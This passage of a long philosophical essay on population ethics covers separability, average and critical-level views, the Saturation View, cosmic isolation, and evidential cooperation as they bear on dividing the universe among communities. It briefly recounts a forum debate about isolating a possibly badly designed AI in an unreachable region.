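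The axiom rules out most theories when we combine it with a few others. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, describe the axioms it is usually combined with. They consider only theories in which a world's value is determined by the lifetime wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it. They give a score of 0 to a life that is exactly as good, for the person living it, as a life without any experiences.

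- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person has which level of wellbeing.
- Strong Pareto: if the same number of people exist, some are better off and nobody is worse off, the world is better.
- Continuity: tiny changes in wellbeing never make the ranking jump.
- Critical levels: for any population, there is a level of wellbeing at which one more person would make the world neither better nor worse.

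If we add separability, only critical-level views remain. They all value a world of *n* people by the formula

*V* = [*g*(*u*₁) − *g*(*c*)] + [*g*(*u*₂) − *g*(*c*)] + … + [*g*(*u*ₙ) − *g*(*c*)]

where *u*₁ is the first person's wellbeing, *c* is the critical level, and *g* is an increasing function that may give extra weight to the worse off. Total utilitarianism is the case in which *c* is 0 and *g* leaves every number as it is.

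The value of *c* must be the same everywhere. Suppose that adding one person at level 3 to Vale's population makes the world neither better nor worse. By separability, this remains true if we add Mere's population to both sides of the comparison and then remove Vale's original population from both sides. So adding a person at level 3 to Mere's population is neutral too.

Every choice of *c* has an uncomfortable result. If *c* is 0, then 200 billion people at level 1 make a better world than 1 billion people at level 100, because their total is higher. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. If *c* is 5, each life at level 1 counts as −4, which avoids that conclusion. But then adding 1,000 people at level 1, whose lives are just worth living, counts as −4,000, which is worse than the −1,500 for adding 100 people in misery at level −10. Anyone who wants to avoid both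 results has to give up separability or one of the assumptions that accompany it.

### Egyptians and aliens

The main argument for separability began as an objection to average utilitarianism. Suppose a couple expect their child to have a wellbeing level of 6. On the average view, the child would make the world better only if the average for everyone who ever lived is below 6, so the couple would need to know how well off the ancient Egyptians were. It seems absurd that research in Egyptology could settle whether to have a baby. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Parfit added the Egyptian example in 1984, so it is now known as the Egyptology objection.

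Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, find it equally absurd that the welfare of aliens in distant galaxies should settle the matter. They are replying to Kalle Grill, who proposes averaging the welfare of those born in each period and adding up the averages. His proposal makes the Egyptians irrelevant to us, but not to a woman in ancient Mesoamerica, who could not have known that Egypt existed. It also gives a couple today a reason to avoid having a child in a year when many cicadas hatch, because a well-off child raises the average more when fewer others are born.

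People who want to divide the future might adapt Grill's idea by taking the average for each galaxy and adding up those averages. Each galaxy would then count on its own, so people who care about averages could accept a division as easily as total utilitarians can. But an example that Tarsney and colleagues use against Grill also works against this version, if we replace his periods with galaxies.

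| | First galaxy | Second galaxy | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Two people at 21 and 31 (average 26) | One person at 11 | 37 |
| After | One person at 30 | Two people at 10 and 20 (average 15) | 45 |

Between the two rows, each of the three people loses a point and the middle one moves to the second galaxy. Everybody is worse off, yet the score rises by 8. The mover was below the average in the galaxy she left and above it in the one she joined, so both averages rise.

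People can reject Egyptology without accepting separability in every case. Tarsney and colleagues give the example of an egalitarian who objects to inequality only between people who deal with each other, such as trading partners or fellow citizens. On this view, a couple might have to consider how their child would compare with the neighbours, but not with the Egyptians. This egalitarian could accept a division in which one galaxy is much richer than another, as long as their inhabitants don't deal with each other.

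There is less room for compromise if only people's wellbeing counts, and not the relationships between them. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, derived the critical-level family from an axiom that concerns only the dead and makes their wellbeing irrelevant to the choices of the living. They also found that a theory of this kind can't discount wellbeing merely because it comes later.

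### Averages that point in opposite directions

The case against separability is that some things people value are facts about a whole population. Suppose that 1 billion people live at Home at level 10, and 99 billion live elsewhere at level 4. Home can add another billion people at level 6.

| | Home's average | The universe's average |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new people | 10 | 4.06 |
| With the new people | 8 | 4.08 |

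An average utilitarian who runs Home should refuse if she considers only Home and agree if she considers everyone. In the second case her decision depends on facts about other galaxies, so the Egyptology objection applies again.

She might reply that how well people's lives go matters more than how many people there are, and that her view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But her view has an implication that is arguably worse. If ten people live at level 10, adding one miserable person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5. So on the average view, it is better to add one life not worth living than two that are.

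Equality is a stronger reason to doubt separability, because it is a relation between people. We can't say whether a new community at level 6 would increase inequality without knowing how everyone else lives. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself, even between strangers in different galaxies, has to reject separability.

### When the rest of the universe is very large

In practice, these views may differ from separable ones less than the examples suggest. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas consider a "background population" of people who will exist at the same levels of wellbeing whatever we choose. They prove that as this population grows, average utilitarianism comes to rank our options as a critical-level view would, with the background population's average wellbeing as the critical level.

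Suppose Home can have either 1 billion people at level 10 or 4 billion at level 7. By Home's own average the smaller population is better. With 99 billion people elsewhere at level 4, the universe's average is 4.06 with the smaller population and 4.12 with the larger, so the larger is better. A view with a critical level of 4 agrees, since it scores the smaller population at 1 × 6 = 6 and the larger at 4 × 3 = 12. If X is the option that the critical-level view prefers and Y is the other, the two views must agree once the background has more than

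(|X| × *V*(Y) − |Y| × *V*(X)) / (*V*(X) − *V*(Y))

people, where |X| is the number of people in X and *V* is the critical-level score. Here that is (4 × 6 − 1 × 12) / (12 − 6), or 2 billion.

The theorem assumes a finite universe and a background population whose average welfare stays fixed as it grows. How large the background has to be depends on the options. If the critical-level view ranks two options equally, the theorem doesn't determine how the average view ranks them. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for views on which extra people matter less as the population grows, but they give no general figure for how many people are enough.

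They also prove that many egalitarian views come to agree with prioritarianism, provided that the whole distribution of wellbeing in the background stays the same. Each person at Home then gets a score based only on her own level, under a rule that depends on the distribution elsewhere. One of their formulas is total wellbeing minus a penalty for the average gap between people. If the penalty is moderate and everyone in a huge background is at the same level, a person at Home counts for her own level minus half the gap between it and the background level. Suppose Home can either put everyone at level 6 or put half its people at 4 and half at 9.

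| Average score per person at Home | Everybody elsewhere at 5 | Everybody elsewhere at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 6 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Half at 4, half at 9 | 5.25 | 4.75 |

Home should choose equality if the rest of the universe is at level 5 and inequality if it is at level 10. When everyone elsewhere is at 10, all of Home's people are below that level, and raising Home's average reduces the gap. It is hard to believe that the case for equality at Home should disappear because strangers in other galaxies became better off.

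At least one view, geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, has much stranger implications. It multiplies the wellbeing of the worst-off person by a fraction such as 0.9, that of the next worst-off by 0.9², and so on. When the background population is large, it prioritizes the slightest gain to a worse-off person over any gain to a better-off one. It also implies that adding one excellent life, just below the best in the background, can be so bad that no number of even better lives makes up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and think it crazy.

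The size of the real background is uncertain. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* puts the number of mammals that have lived since the dinosaurs died out at 6.6 × 10¹⁷ or more. Even if we discount them heavily for their small brains and short lives, they are equivalent to about 10¹³ people, a thousand times as many as are alive now. But a civilisation spread across the galaxies might include 10⁵² people, and mammals are a negligible background to a choice on that scale. Tarsney and Thomas note that the universe is at least 154 times larger than the part we can reach, so if civilisations are common, more than 99% of them are beyond our influence. They stress that this is speculation.

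In a divided future, however, each community would control only a few of the billions of galaxies, and the rest would be background to its choices. An average utilitarian with one galaxy could treat it as a critical-level utilitarian would, and fill it with as many people as possible whose welfare is above the average elsewhere. She would still object to regions with vast numbers of mediocre lives, because they lower the average she cares about.

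Her view would also let her neighbours manipulate her. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in Andromeda, who can exchange messages but can't otherwise affect each other. Suppose the Milky Way can hold either 1 billion people at level 10 or 100 billion at level 1. The smaller population has the higher average within the Milky Way. But if the Andromedans breed more than 10 billion small animals with bland lives at level 0, and send proof, the larger population gives the higher average across both galaxies, so the average utilitarians must choose it, as total utilitarians want. They can't manipulate the Andromedans in return, because what they do at home makes no difference to what total utilitarians think best in Andromeda. An earlier version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* adds that this may not work if the rest of the universe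 already holds a huge population, since the animals would then hardly change the average.

### A universe full of copies

In *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill appeals to variety to argue against separability. The paper is a draft of a theory he is developing with Christian Tarsney. He compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In one, everyone has an excellent life and no two lives are much alike, though some are slightly better than others. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first. He thinks the varied world is better.

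Two standard axioms, Pareto and anonymity, imply the opposite. If we raise everyone in the varied world to the level of its best-off member, that world gets better, by Pareto. It then has the same levels of wellbeing as the world of copies, so the two are equally good, by anonymity. The world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world. To avoid this, MacAskill accepts the two axioms only for comparing worlds with the same variety.

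His theory, the Saturation View, can be pictured as a map of every possible kind of experience, with similar kinds close together and a lamp at each point. Every good experience sends current to its own lamp and to the lamps nearby, in proportion to how good it is. Each extra unit of current brightens a lamp less than the one before, and a lamp's brightness has an upper limit. The value of a world is the total brightness of this map minus the total brightness of a matching map for bad experiences.

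In MacAskill's simplest illustration, a lamp with current *x* has brightness *x*/(*x* + 1). Suppose each lamp stands for a way of life, and each of 100 regions sends one unit of current to the lamp for its own way of life. If all the regions live the same way, the total value is 100/101, or about 0.99. If they follow ten ways of life, with ten regions each, it is 10 × 10/11, or about 9.1. If every region is different, it is 50. The illustration exaggerates how quickly additional copies lose value. MacAskill thinks a second copy of a blissful life is worth almost as much as the first, and that the loss becomes large only after an enormous number of copies.

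Under this theory, two populations count separately if they light different parts of the map. So the Egyptians have no bearing on whether to have a child whose experiences are unlike theirs. Forethought's draft suggests that if exact replicas of Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would seem natural to take this into account before creating another. MacAskill expects any one experience to light only a tiny part of the map, so in ordinary cases his theory would agree closely with total utilitarianism. He compares total utilitarianism to Newton's physics, which works well except in unusual conditions.

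The theory also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because it assumes that barely good experiences can light only a small part of the map, however many there are. MacAskill gives some independent arguments for this assumption, but he admits that he can also justify it by the conclusions it avoids, so avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is weaker evidence for the theory.

### Does the thousandth torture matter less?

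Critics object that separability still fails when there are large enough numbers of similar lives. Suppose that Mere is about to permit some form of torture. Under the simple brightness formula, the first unit of that kind of suffering makes the universe worse by 0.5. If other galaxies already contain 99 such units, one more makes it worse by only about 0.0001, though the victim in Mere suffers just as much. Likewise, a deeply happy life adds almost nothing if enough people elsewhere have had one like it, and we may never be able to find out whether they have.

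MacAskill calls the problem "cheap suffering" and regards how his theory handles very bad worlds as the strongest argument against it. He replies that any theory that limits how bad a world can be and weighs outcomes by their probabilities will face a similar problem. Suppose we think the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. We can do something that would add one barely good life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. If the second universe is already close enough to the limit, the trillion lives make it so little worse that, according to such a theory, we should do it.

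Removing the limit causes a different problem. If suffering adds up while good experiences level off, we should choose a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering over a near-certain utopia that carries a minuscule chance of something sufficiently worse. MacAskill would rather keep the limit but set it so low that additional suffering matters little only when there are astronomical numbers of near-copies, where he thinks our intuitions may be unreliable.

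This is a reasonable defence, but it also weakens his case against total utilitarianism. The Repugnant Conclusion depends on astronomical numbers too, so if we distrust our intuitions about them, we have less reason to object to it. The numbers in a divided future could well be astronomical, so people planning one can't treat suffering that counts for little as a remote possibility.

In a follow-up post, also called *The Saturation View*, MacAskill answers other critics, including Elliott Thornley, who objected that moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill replies that most of us would choose a long life of many wonderful experiences over one in which we repeat our best moment forever, even if repetition never bored us. Including moments that fall short of the best is no objection to the varied life, because they make it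 richer as a whole. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a person who chooses a varied life gets to enjoy the variety, but nobody lives all the lives in a varied universe. MacAskill answers that the boundaries between people may not matter much morally, which many of his critics would dispute.

He is less sure that varied tortures are worse than the same torture repeated. For people who think they are not, he suggests treating all suffering as a single kind. Suffering of any sort would then reduce the importance of every other sort, so suffering that takes few resources to produce would become more common unless the limit on badness were much higher.

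A reader of MacAskill's post raised a further worry. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every kind of experience already exists infinitely many times, so creating more of any of them adds no value and nothing we do can matter. The draft considers using a number system with infinitely small quantities, in which one more good life still makes a tiny difference. We could then rank our options even in such a universe.

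### Wanting other people to live differently

People can value variety without accepting the whole Saturation View. This value is universe-wide, because how much variety a region adds depends on what the other regions contain. In most of the earlier examples, caring about other people's regions made a division harder to accept. But someone who values variety has a reason to welcome a division, because she wants other people to live differently from her.

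Suppose that 100 regions can each follow one of two ways of life, and that someone values a way of life with *x* regions at *x*/(*x* + 10) and adds the two values to score the universe. If all 100 regions follow one way of life, her score is 0.91. If each has half, it is 1.67. She therefore prefers a sure half to an even chance of everything, even if fighting does no damage, because whoever wins would impose one way of life everywhere. If her own community held all 100 regions, she would be glad to give ten of them to its rival, which would raise her score to 1.4.

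More communities would please her too. Ten ways of life with ten regions each would score 5. In the toy model, each additional community lowered the highest level of aversion at which a division could work, so it helps if some bargainers think a future is better for having many ideals.

She would not like every division. To her, Bostrom's plan to fill most of the universe with hedonium would be nearly the same as a universe of copies. She would prefer Baum and Owe's version, which gives a slice to each set of moral values. MacAskill argues that a future full of joyful and very different lives might still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all of them were human-inspired, with no alien or artificial kinds. That is a reason to give some galaxies to ideals that present-day people find strange, but not to allow slavery or torture, because variety makes a world better only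 when the lives are good.

A division doesn't guarantee variety either. Communities that each look for the best possible life may all find the same one, making the universe uniform even though nobody wanted that. MacAskill therefore describes variety as a possible "moral public good", which people who value it might secure by agreeing to live in different ways.

Such an agreement would bring back some of the interference that a division was meant to prevent. If Vale's people tired of their old customs and wanted to copy Mere, people elsewhere who value variety would have a reason to object. They might even want a hard way of life to continue because it was rare, even if the people living it would rather stop. MacAskill noticed a similar problem with his own theory. If its basic units were whole lives, it could imply that people with unusual lives should be helped before worse-off people with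 ordinary ones. This is partly why he prefers to use experiences instead.

An arbiter who valued variety among regions would favour whichever community was least like the rest. Communities would then have a reason to exaggerate how unusual they are.

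## Does it matter if the regions can never affect one another?

Communities that trade, compromise or compare their average welfare need some way to find out how the others live. In the very long run most of them probably won't have one, because the expansion of space will causally isolate each group of galaxies. Nothing that happens in one group will then affect anyone outside it or be visible to them. Nosy preferences about places that are permanently out of reach may seem pointless, so isolation might solve the problem they pose even though borders and firewalls don't.

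### How expansion isolates the regions

Gravity holds galaxies together in groups and clusters, while the space between the groups expands. In the standard model of cosmology, the distance between groups will eventually double about every 12 billion years, until light can no longer cross it. Estimates vary for when our Local Group will be isolated. Ord's is about 150 billion years from now, while *Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe* puts it some 10 billion years later and describes the result as a cosmos of "island universes". Nagamine and Loeb, in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, simulated our surroundings and found that the only massive galaxy left within our reach will be the one formed by the merger of the Milky Way and Andromeda.

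If people living ordinary human lives kept only the Milky Way and utilitarians took every other galaxy, that merger would leave the two communities sharing a galaxy. The people living ordinary lives should ask for the whole Local Group instead, which would leave the utilitarians with only 54 fewer galaxies out of some 20 billion.

Some galaxies are already so far apart that no signal sent from one today will ever reach the other. This is true, for example, of two galaxies that lie 15 billion light years from Earth in opposite directions, and so 30 billion light years from each other. Ord calculates that the largest sphere in which every point can still affect every other has a radius of 8.2 billion light years and contains about 2 billion galaxies. A ship leaving Earth at almost the speed of light could travel twice that far, but beyond that radius its crew could never get a message back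 to Earth. So we would never hear back from nearly nine in ten of the galaxies we could reach.

Ord also expects that most lives could be lived after the groups separate. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy when the surroundings are colder, and in 500 billion years the radiation that fills space would be about a trillionth as warm as it is now. The same energy might then power a trillion times as much computing, though Ord treats this as an upper bound because hardware may not work at such temperatures. If Mere's bliss machines are computers, Mere has good reason to leave most of them switched off until Vale can no longer see them.

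Isolation also weakens any treaty that relies on retaliation. Ord estimates that nearby groups could exchange hundreds of messages and replies before they lose contact. But if Vale and Mere know which exchange will be the last, neither can punish cheating in that exchange, so each can expect the other to cheat. The threat of retaliation in the last exchange then can't deter cheating in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange.

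All of this depends on the acceleration continuing. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported that astronomers were relieved it has not stopped. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the leading theory. *ΛCDM* (2025) describes an extreme model, based on data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, in which the acceleration is already over. The model is suspect because it would mean we live at a very special time, just after dark energy appeared and then faded. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, fitted a different model and found a 93.8% preference, conditional on that model being right, for a future that may end in collapse. If the acceleration stops for good, the regions may always be able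 to affect one another, and communities will have to live with each other's nosy preferences indefinitely.

### Can an unseen region make your life worse?

Suppose a woman in Vale watches Mere through a telescope as the two regions lose contact. Mere gradually grows dimmer and redder, and events there seem to slow down, never quite reaching the moment of separation. She will never find out whether Mere switched on its machines afterwards. If it did, is she worse off?

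The answer depends on what determines a person's wellbeing, or welfare, which is how well her life goes for her. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, considered the view that a person's life goes better whenever any of her desires is fulfilled. In a case philosophers now often call the stranger on the train, he imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. On this view the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible.

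Parfit compared this with the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. He imagined an exile who can't communicate with her children. If an avalanche kills one of them and she never learns of it, her life has not gone worse on this theory, even though she desperately wanted the child to live. But if she tried hard to bring her children up well and her mistakes ruined their lives, one of her main projects has failed, and her life has gone worse even if she never knows.

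Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, argues that this theory uses the wrong test for which desires count. He imagines an author under a repressive regime whose friend smuggles his manuscript abroad, where it is a great success, but the author never hears about it. The author's desire was about his own life, yet Forrester thinks its fulfilment benefits him no more than the stranger's recovery benefited Parfit, because neither is aware that his desire has come true. If Parfit later learned of the recovery, Forrester thinks he would be better off, although the desire was never about his own life. On Forrester's view, a satisfied desire benefits us only while we have it and are aware that it is satisfied.

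Some philosophers defend a stricter condition, the experience requirement, under which two people can differ in welfare only if their experiences differ. It implies that someone who wants not to be deceived is no worse off if her friends deceive her perfectly than if they are honest. Parfit's Success Theory implies that she is worse off. We needn't settle this dispute to see how isolation affects most nosy preferences, because the Success Theory, Forrester's view and the experience requirement all imply that the woman in Vale is no worse off when Mere switches on its machines.

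The theories do give different answers about founders. Suppose that people from Vale settled Mere, wrote its laws and wanted above all to create a decent society. If Mere adopts slavery because of a flaw in those laws, the Success Theory implies that the founders' lives went worse, even if they died long before. Forrester would say they lost nothing, since none of them knew. It is hard to be sure who is right, but few people in any region would have this kind of stake in another.

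This result would simplify the planner's sum in the town where neighbours want to ban a woman's private prayers. If she prayed in an isolated galaxy, they would gain nothing from a ban, and neither would a trillion others who wanted one. The planner wouldn't have to launder anyone's preferences or decide whose motives were hostile. Harsanyi would object that people want things to be true, not merely to believe them. He was right about that, but it doesn't follow that people are harmed whenever those things are false. Parfit's exile wants her child to be alive, yet this doesn't show that the avalanche that kills the child harms *her*.

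The neighbours might still lie awake imagining the prayers, and that would affect their welfare. But they would be just as upset if the woman had stopped praying years ago, because no news could reach them. Only what they learned before the separation could reassure them.

### Distance and the victims

None of this helps a person under torture in Mere. Parfit's stranger got better, and that was good for the stranger even if no one else heard about it. If Parfit could have left him medicine before they parted, it would have been strange to keep it just because Parfit would never find out whether it worked.

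The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the example of a gift to a development charity to distinguish what is morally good from what is good for the person who does it. The gift may be morally good, and it may benefit the people it reaches, without being good for the donor. Similarly, a campaigner in Vale who wants no torture in Mere is not asking for a benefit to herself, so telling her that she won't get one doesn't answer her complaint. Isolation therefore removes nearly every complaint onlookers could make on their own behalf, but leaves their complaints on behalf of victims as strong as before.

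Separation also leaves in place some complaints that involve no obvious victim. The man who hates plastic grass has nothing to complain about once he can never see it or hear of it. But the neighbours who think the prayers wrong God will still object, since they don't believe that space can expand beyond God's reach. An average utilitarian also still has to count galaxies she can never observe, as she did with the distant aliens.

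After the separation, the people of Vale seem to have no responsibility for what happens in Mere, because people can't have a duty to do the impossible. But their ancestors agree to the division while they can still influence it, just as Parfit could still have left the medicine. Ord thinks that one of the main tasks before the groups separate is to set each settlement off in a good direction.

For anyone worried about victims, isolation makes a division worse, because it removes the safeguards that Mill relied on when he tolerated polygamy among the Mormons. People in an isolated region cannot leave or call for help, and missionaries cannot reach them.

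### Half a universe that nobody will see

Contributors to an online forum on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, once argued about a related case. One of them imagined a universe about to split into two halves that can never interact again. You live in the left half, and before the split you may put a powerful AI system in the right half. He thought this would be safer than running the system in your own half, because even a badly designed one could not kill you and would probably just leave its half worthless.

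Another contributor did not see how the right half could matter. He thought of utility, the score an agent tries to raise, as something we calculate from what we observe, and nobody would ever observe the right half. The first contributor replied that we can have beliefs about how a place will develop without seeing it. He would rather start a universe that fills with flourishing people than one that fills with suffering, even if he never saw either. The critic answered that he felt the same about places he could never see as about the many places he could look at but never does. Others added that the separation lowers the stakes only to the extent that you don't care about the right half. If you do care, an AI system that fills it with misery has done serious damage by your standards.

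The critic's definition fits welfare better than it fits values. Suppose you can fill the right half with flourishing or with torture, and someone offers you a penny to choose torture, along with a pill that will make you forget you were asked. An agent whose utility depends only on what it will observe would take the penny. Such an agent is possible, and the gardener who cares only about her own roses comes close. Most people would refuse the penny, which suggests that they care about what happens in places they will never observe.

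### Cooperation without contact

People who care about regions they can never reach may be able to do something for them after all. Caspar Oesterheld developed the idea in 2017, and its usual name is evidential cooperation in large worlds. Forethought applies it to its million galaxy owners, who choose between simulations of themselves and a shared good. The argument goes like this:

1. The universe is probably large enough to contain many agents who will never be in contact with us. Some may be alien civilisations beyond our reach.
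2. Some of them reason much as we do, so what we decide is evidence about what they will decide.
3. We should choose the action that we would most like to learn we had chosen, given everything it would be evidence for. This principle is called evidential decision theory.
4. If we serve values that many of these agents share, we gain evidence that they will do so too. If we care about what happens in their regions, that is a reason to do it.

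To see how large the effect could be, suppose that an owner values a galaxy of her own simulations at 1 and a galaxy of the shared good at 0.001, wherever it is. She has no contact with the million other owners. She thinks that if she chooses the shared good, each of them is one percentage point more likely to choose it than if she doesn't. Her choice is then evidence for 10,000 more galaxies of the shared good, which are worth 10 to her, so she should give up her simulations. In general, if *v* is the value of the shared good, *N* the number of other owners and *r* the difference in probability, she should choose the shared good when

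*v*(1 + *Nr*) > 1

Under an ordinary contract, each owner would like to keep making simulations while the others contribute to the shared good. Here, an owner who tries this gains evidence that the others are trying it too, so no inspector has to check on anyone.

The same reasoning might apply to Vale and Mere after they lose contact, if each still gains 1 point from its own practice and loses 3 from the other's. Suppose Vale thinks there is a 70% chance that Mere will stop if Vale stops, and a 20% chance if Vale carries on. If Vale stops, it can expect 0 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.9. If it carries on, it can expect 1 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.4, so it should stop. With these scores, stopping is better whenever the first probability exceeds the second by more than 1/3.

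### The reply of causal decision theorists

Causal decision theorists reject the third step. They hold that we should choose the action that *causes* the best results. Vale's decision has no effect on Mere, and whatever Mere does, Vale scores 1 point more by carrying on.

They often support this with a medical example. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer. Learning that you smoke would be bad news, because it would suggest that you have the gene. But quitting would be pointless, since it wouldn't change your genes. In their view, Vale would be making the same mistake if it closed its farms to get good news about Mere.

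Evidential decision theorists can answer that a smoker who notices her own craving already has the bad news, so she learns nothing more by lighting a cigarette. This is a good answer about smoking, but it weakens the case for cooperation at a distance. Vale's people also know a lot about their own values and habits of thought before they decide. If they already know from this what to expect from Mere, their decision adds little evidence, and the difference in probability may fall well below a third.

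Defenders of evidential cooperation can reply that nobody knows where her own reasoning will lead until she has finished it, and that agents who reason alike share this last step. The reply is most convincing for exact copies. If two copies of a computer program run in sealed rooms and each must choose whether to cooperate or cheat, each can be certain that the other will choose as it does. Causal decision theorists still advise each copy to cheat, which leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. This seems to be a weakness in their theory.

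Unlike copies, though, Vale and Mere have to reason alike while valuing different things. Forethought reports that its authors disagree about how often that happens. If agents who reason as we do mostly want what we want, we have little to gain from serving anyone else's values.

Even if the galaxy owner's choice is only weak evidence about what each other owner will choose, the expected gains add up when there are many owners. Choosing the shared good gains her about 9 points by evidential reasoning and loses her about 1 by causal reasoning. If she is unsure which theory is right and weighs each by what is at stake, she should choose the shared good as long as she thinks evidential decision theory is at least 10% likely to be correct. With a trillion other owners, a much smaller probability would be enough. It is hard to know whether that is a reason to cooperate or to distrust this way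 of weighing theories. Planners would be unwise to rely on this reasoning instead of safeguards they can set up before the regions separate.

The argument also gives a purely self-regarding community no reason to cooperate. On another forum, a sceptic asked how he could benefit from goods that people make in another universe and can never send to him. The reply was that the case for cooperating depends on people caring about what exists there. If Parfit and Forrester are right, the galaxy owner who gives up her simulations still does not improve her own life, because she will never learn whether anyone else did the same. She does it because she thinks the universe is better with more of the shared good in it. The people with a reason to cooperate are therefore those who object to what happens even in regions that can never affect them.

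## Values that forbid something everywhere

Some people want a practice to happen nowhere, not even in galaxies they can never see or reach. The practice may be torture, slavery, blasphemy or the alteration of wild nature. A division gives each community full say over its own regions, including the power to do things that others want nobody to do anywhere.

### What people mean by "nowhere"

Suppose the future contains 10 billion regions, a few of which keep slaves. An abolitionist may think that each slave region makes the universe worse by a certain amount, which enough good elsewhere could outweigh. She says slavery should exist nowhere because she sees no excuse for it, but she would much rather have ten slave regions than a thousand. Her value system is additively separable, and she can accept a division of the future if slavery is rare enough.

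A stricter abolitionist also wants as few slave regions as possible, but thinks that no amount of good elsewhere can make up for even one. Karl Popper held a similar view about suffering. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he argued that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain, and that governments should try to reduce avoidable suffering rather than maximise happiness. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering would have to kill everybody if he had a weapon that could do it instantly and painlessly. Most people who put suffering first also think that killing is wrong, so they can reject this conclusion. It is harder for them to justify settling the galaxies at all, because 10 billion inhabited regions will almost certainly contain some terrible suffering. But if others will settle the galaxies anyway, the strict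 abolitionist has good reason to help write the treaty.

Few people can hold a zero-tolerance value about slavery, because it implies that freeing the slaves in a thousand regions achieves nothing while one other region still has slavery. A zero-tolerance value about wildness is easier to hold. Someone who wants the universe beyond the solar system to stay untouched loses that for good when the first probe lands, though she would probably still want to keep the next planet untouched.

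People who want to preserve other worlds also differ about what is wrong with changing them. Baum and Owe describe the view of the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston, who values astronomical processes as the creative forces behind everything in the universe, including life on Earth. On such a view, each planet left alone is a separate gain. Robert Sparrow argued in 1999 that people who would remake a planet such as Mars show hubris and a blindness to beauty, which is a fault in them as well as a loss to Mars. Rolston's followers might accept "planetary parks", where settlers keep part of a planet in its original state, an earlier proposal to which Baum and Owe trace their own. Sparrow's followers might care more about whether their own community takes part in remaking planets.

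### Ten billion chances to fail

Suppose that everybody agrees to ban some atrocity, such as mass torture, and nobody intends to break the ban. Governments can still go wrong. Say that each of 10 billion self-governing regions has a one-in-a-billion chance of committing the atrocity at some point in its history. This is a much lower risk than any government on Earth could honestly claim. The expected number of atrocities is

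10,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 10

If the regions fail independently of each other, the chance that it happens nowhere is

(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^10,000,000,000 ≈ *e*⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.005%

| Chance of an atrocity in each region | Expected number among 10 billion regions | Chance that it happens nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 10 | 0.005% |
| One in 10 billion | 1 | 37% |
| One in 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% |
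| One in a trillion | 0.01 | 99% |

These figures would not alarm the first abolitionist. If each good region adds 1 point and each atrocity subtracts a million, ten atrocities would remove 10 million points out of 10 billion, or 0.1%. She would prefer an empty universe only if each atrocity cancelled out more than a billion good regions. Someone with a zero-tolerance value would see only a 0.005% chance that the future is worth anything, and might well prefer to gamble on controlling all of it.

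They would also value better safeguards very differently. Cutting the risk in each region from one in a billion to one in a trillion gains the first abolitionist about a tenth of a percent, but it raises the chance of success for the person with the zero-tolerance value from almost nothing to 99%.

The expected number of atrocities depends as much on the period the risk covers as on the number of regions. If each region had a one-in-a-billion risk of an atrocity every million years, rather than over its whole history, we should expect about 1.5 million atrocities in the 150 billion years before the groups of galaxies lose contact.

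The calculation also assumes that the regions fail independently. Suppose instead that they all copy one constitution with a hidden flaw, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading every region to commit the atrocity. Otherwise none does. The expected number of regions that commit it is still ten, but the chance that none does is now 99.9999999%. Someone with a zero-tolerance value would greatly prefer this. The first abolitionist would be indifferent, and anyone who especially dreads a universe full of torture would want the constitutions to differ.

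### A short code for every region

The usual remedy is a universal code that bans a few things in every region and leaves everything else to each community.

*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the epilogue, people receive shares of the galaxies, and universal rights forbid slavery and torture in every galaxy, whoever owns it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group kept this material out of the main text because it worried that descriptions of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

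The project admits that slavery and torture are hard to define, and that even a superintelligent AI might need to think for some time to find their exact limits. The open questions include which experiences are bad at all, and whether a painful experience is acceptable if a very good life depends on it. One reader asked why AI systems that could answer these questions shouldn't also settle the rest of ethics before anyone signs a treaty. A project member agreed that people should rely on the AIs for such questions, but thought making them good enough at philosophy could be very difficult.

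Leaving the definitions for later would be risky. If Vale and Mere signed a code that banned torture, Vale might think it ruled out some of Mere's machines, and Mere might think it ruled out Vale's farms. They would not discover the disagreement until the first inspection.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

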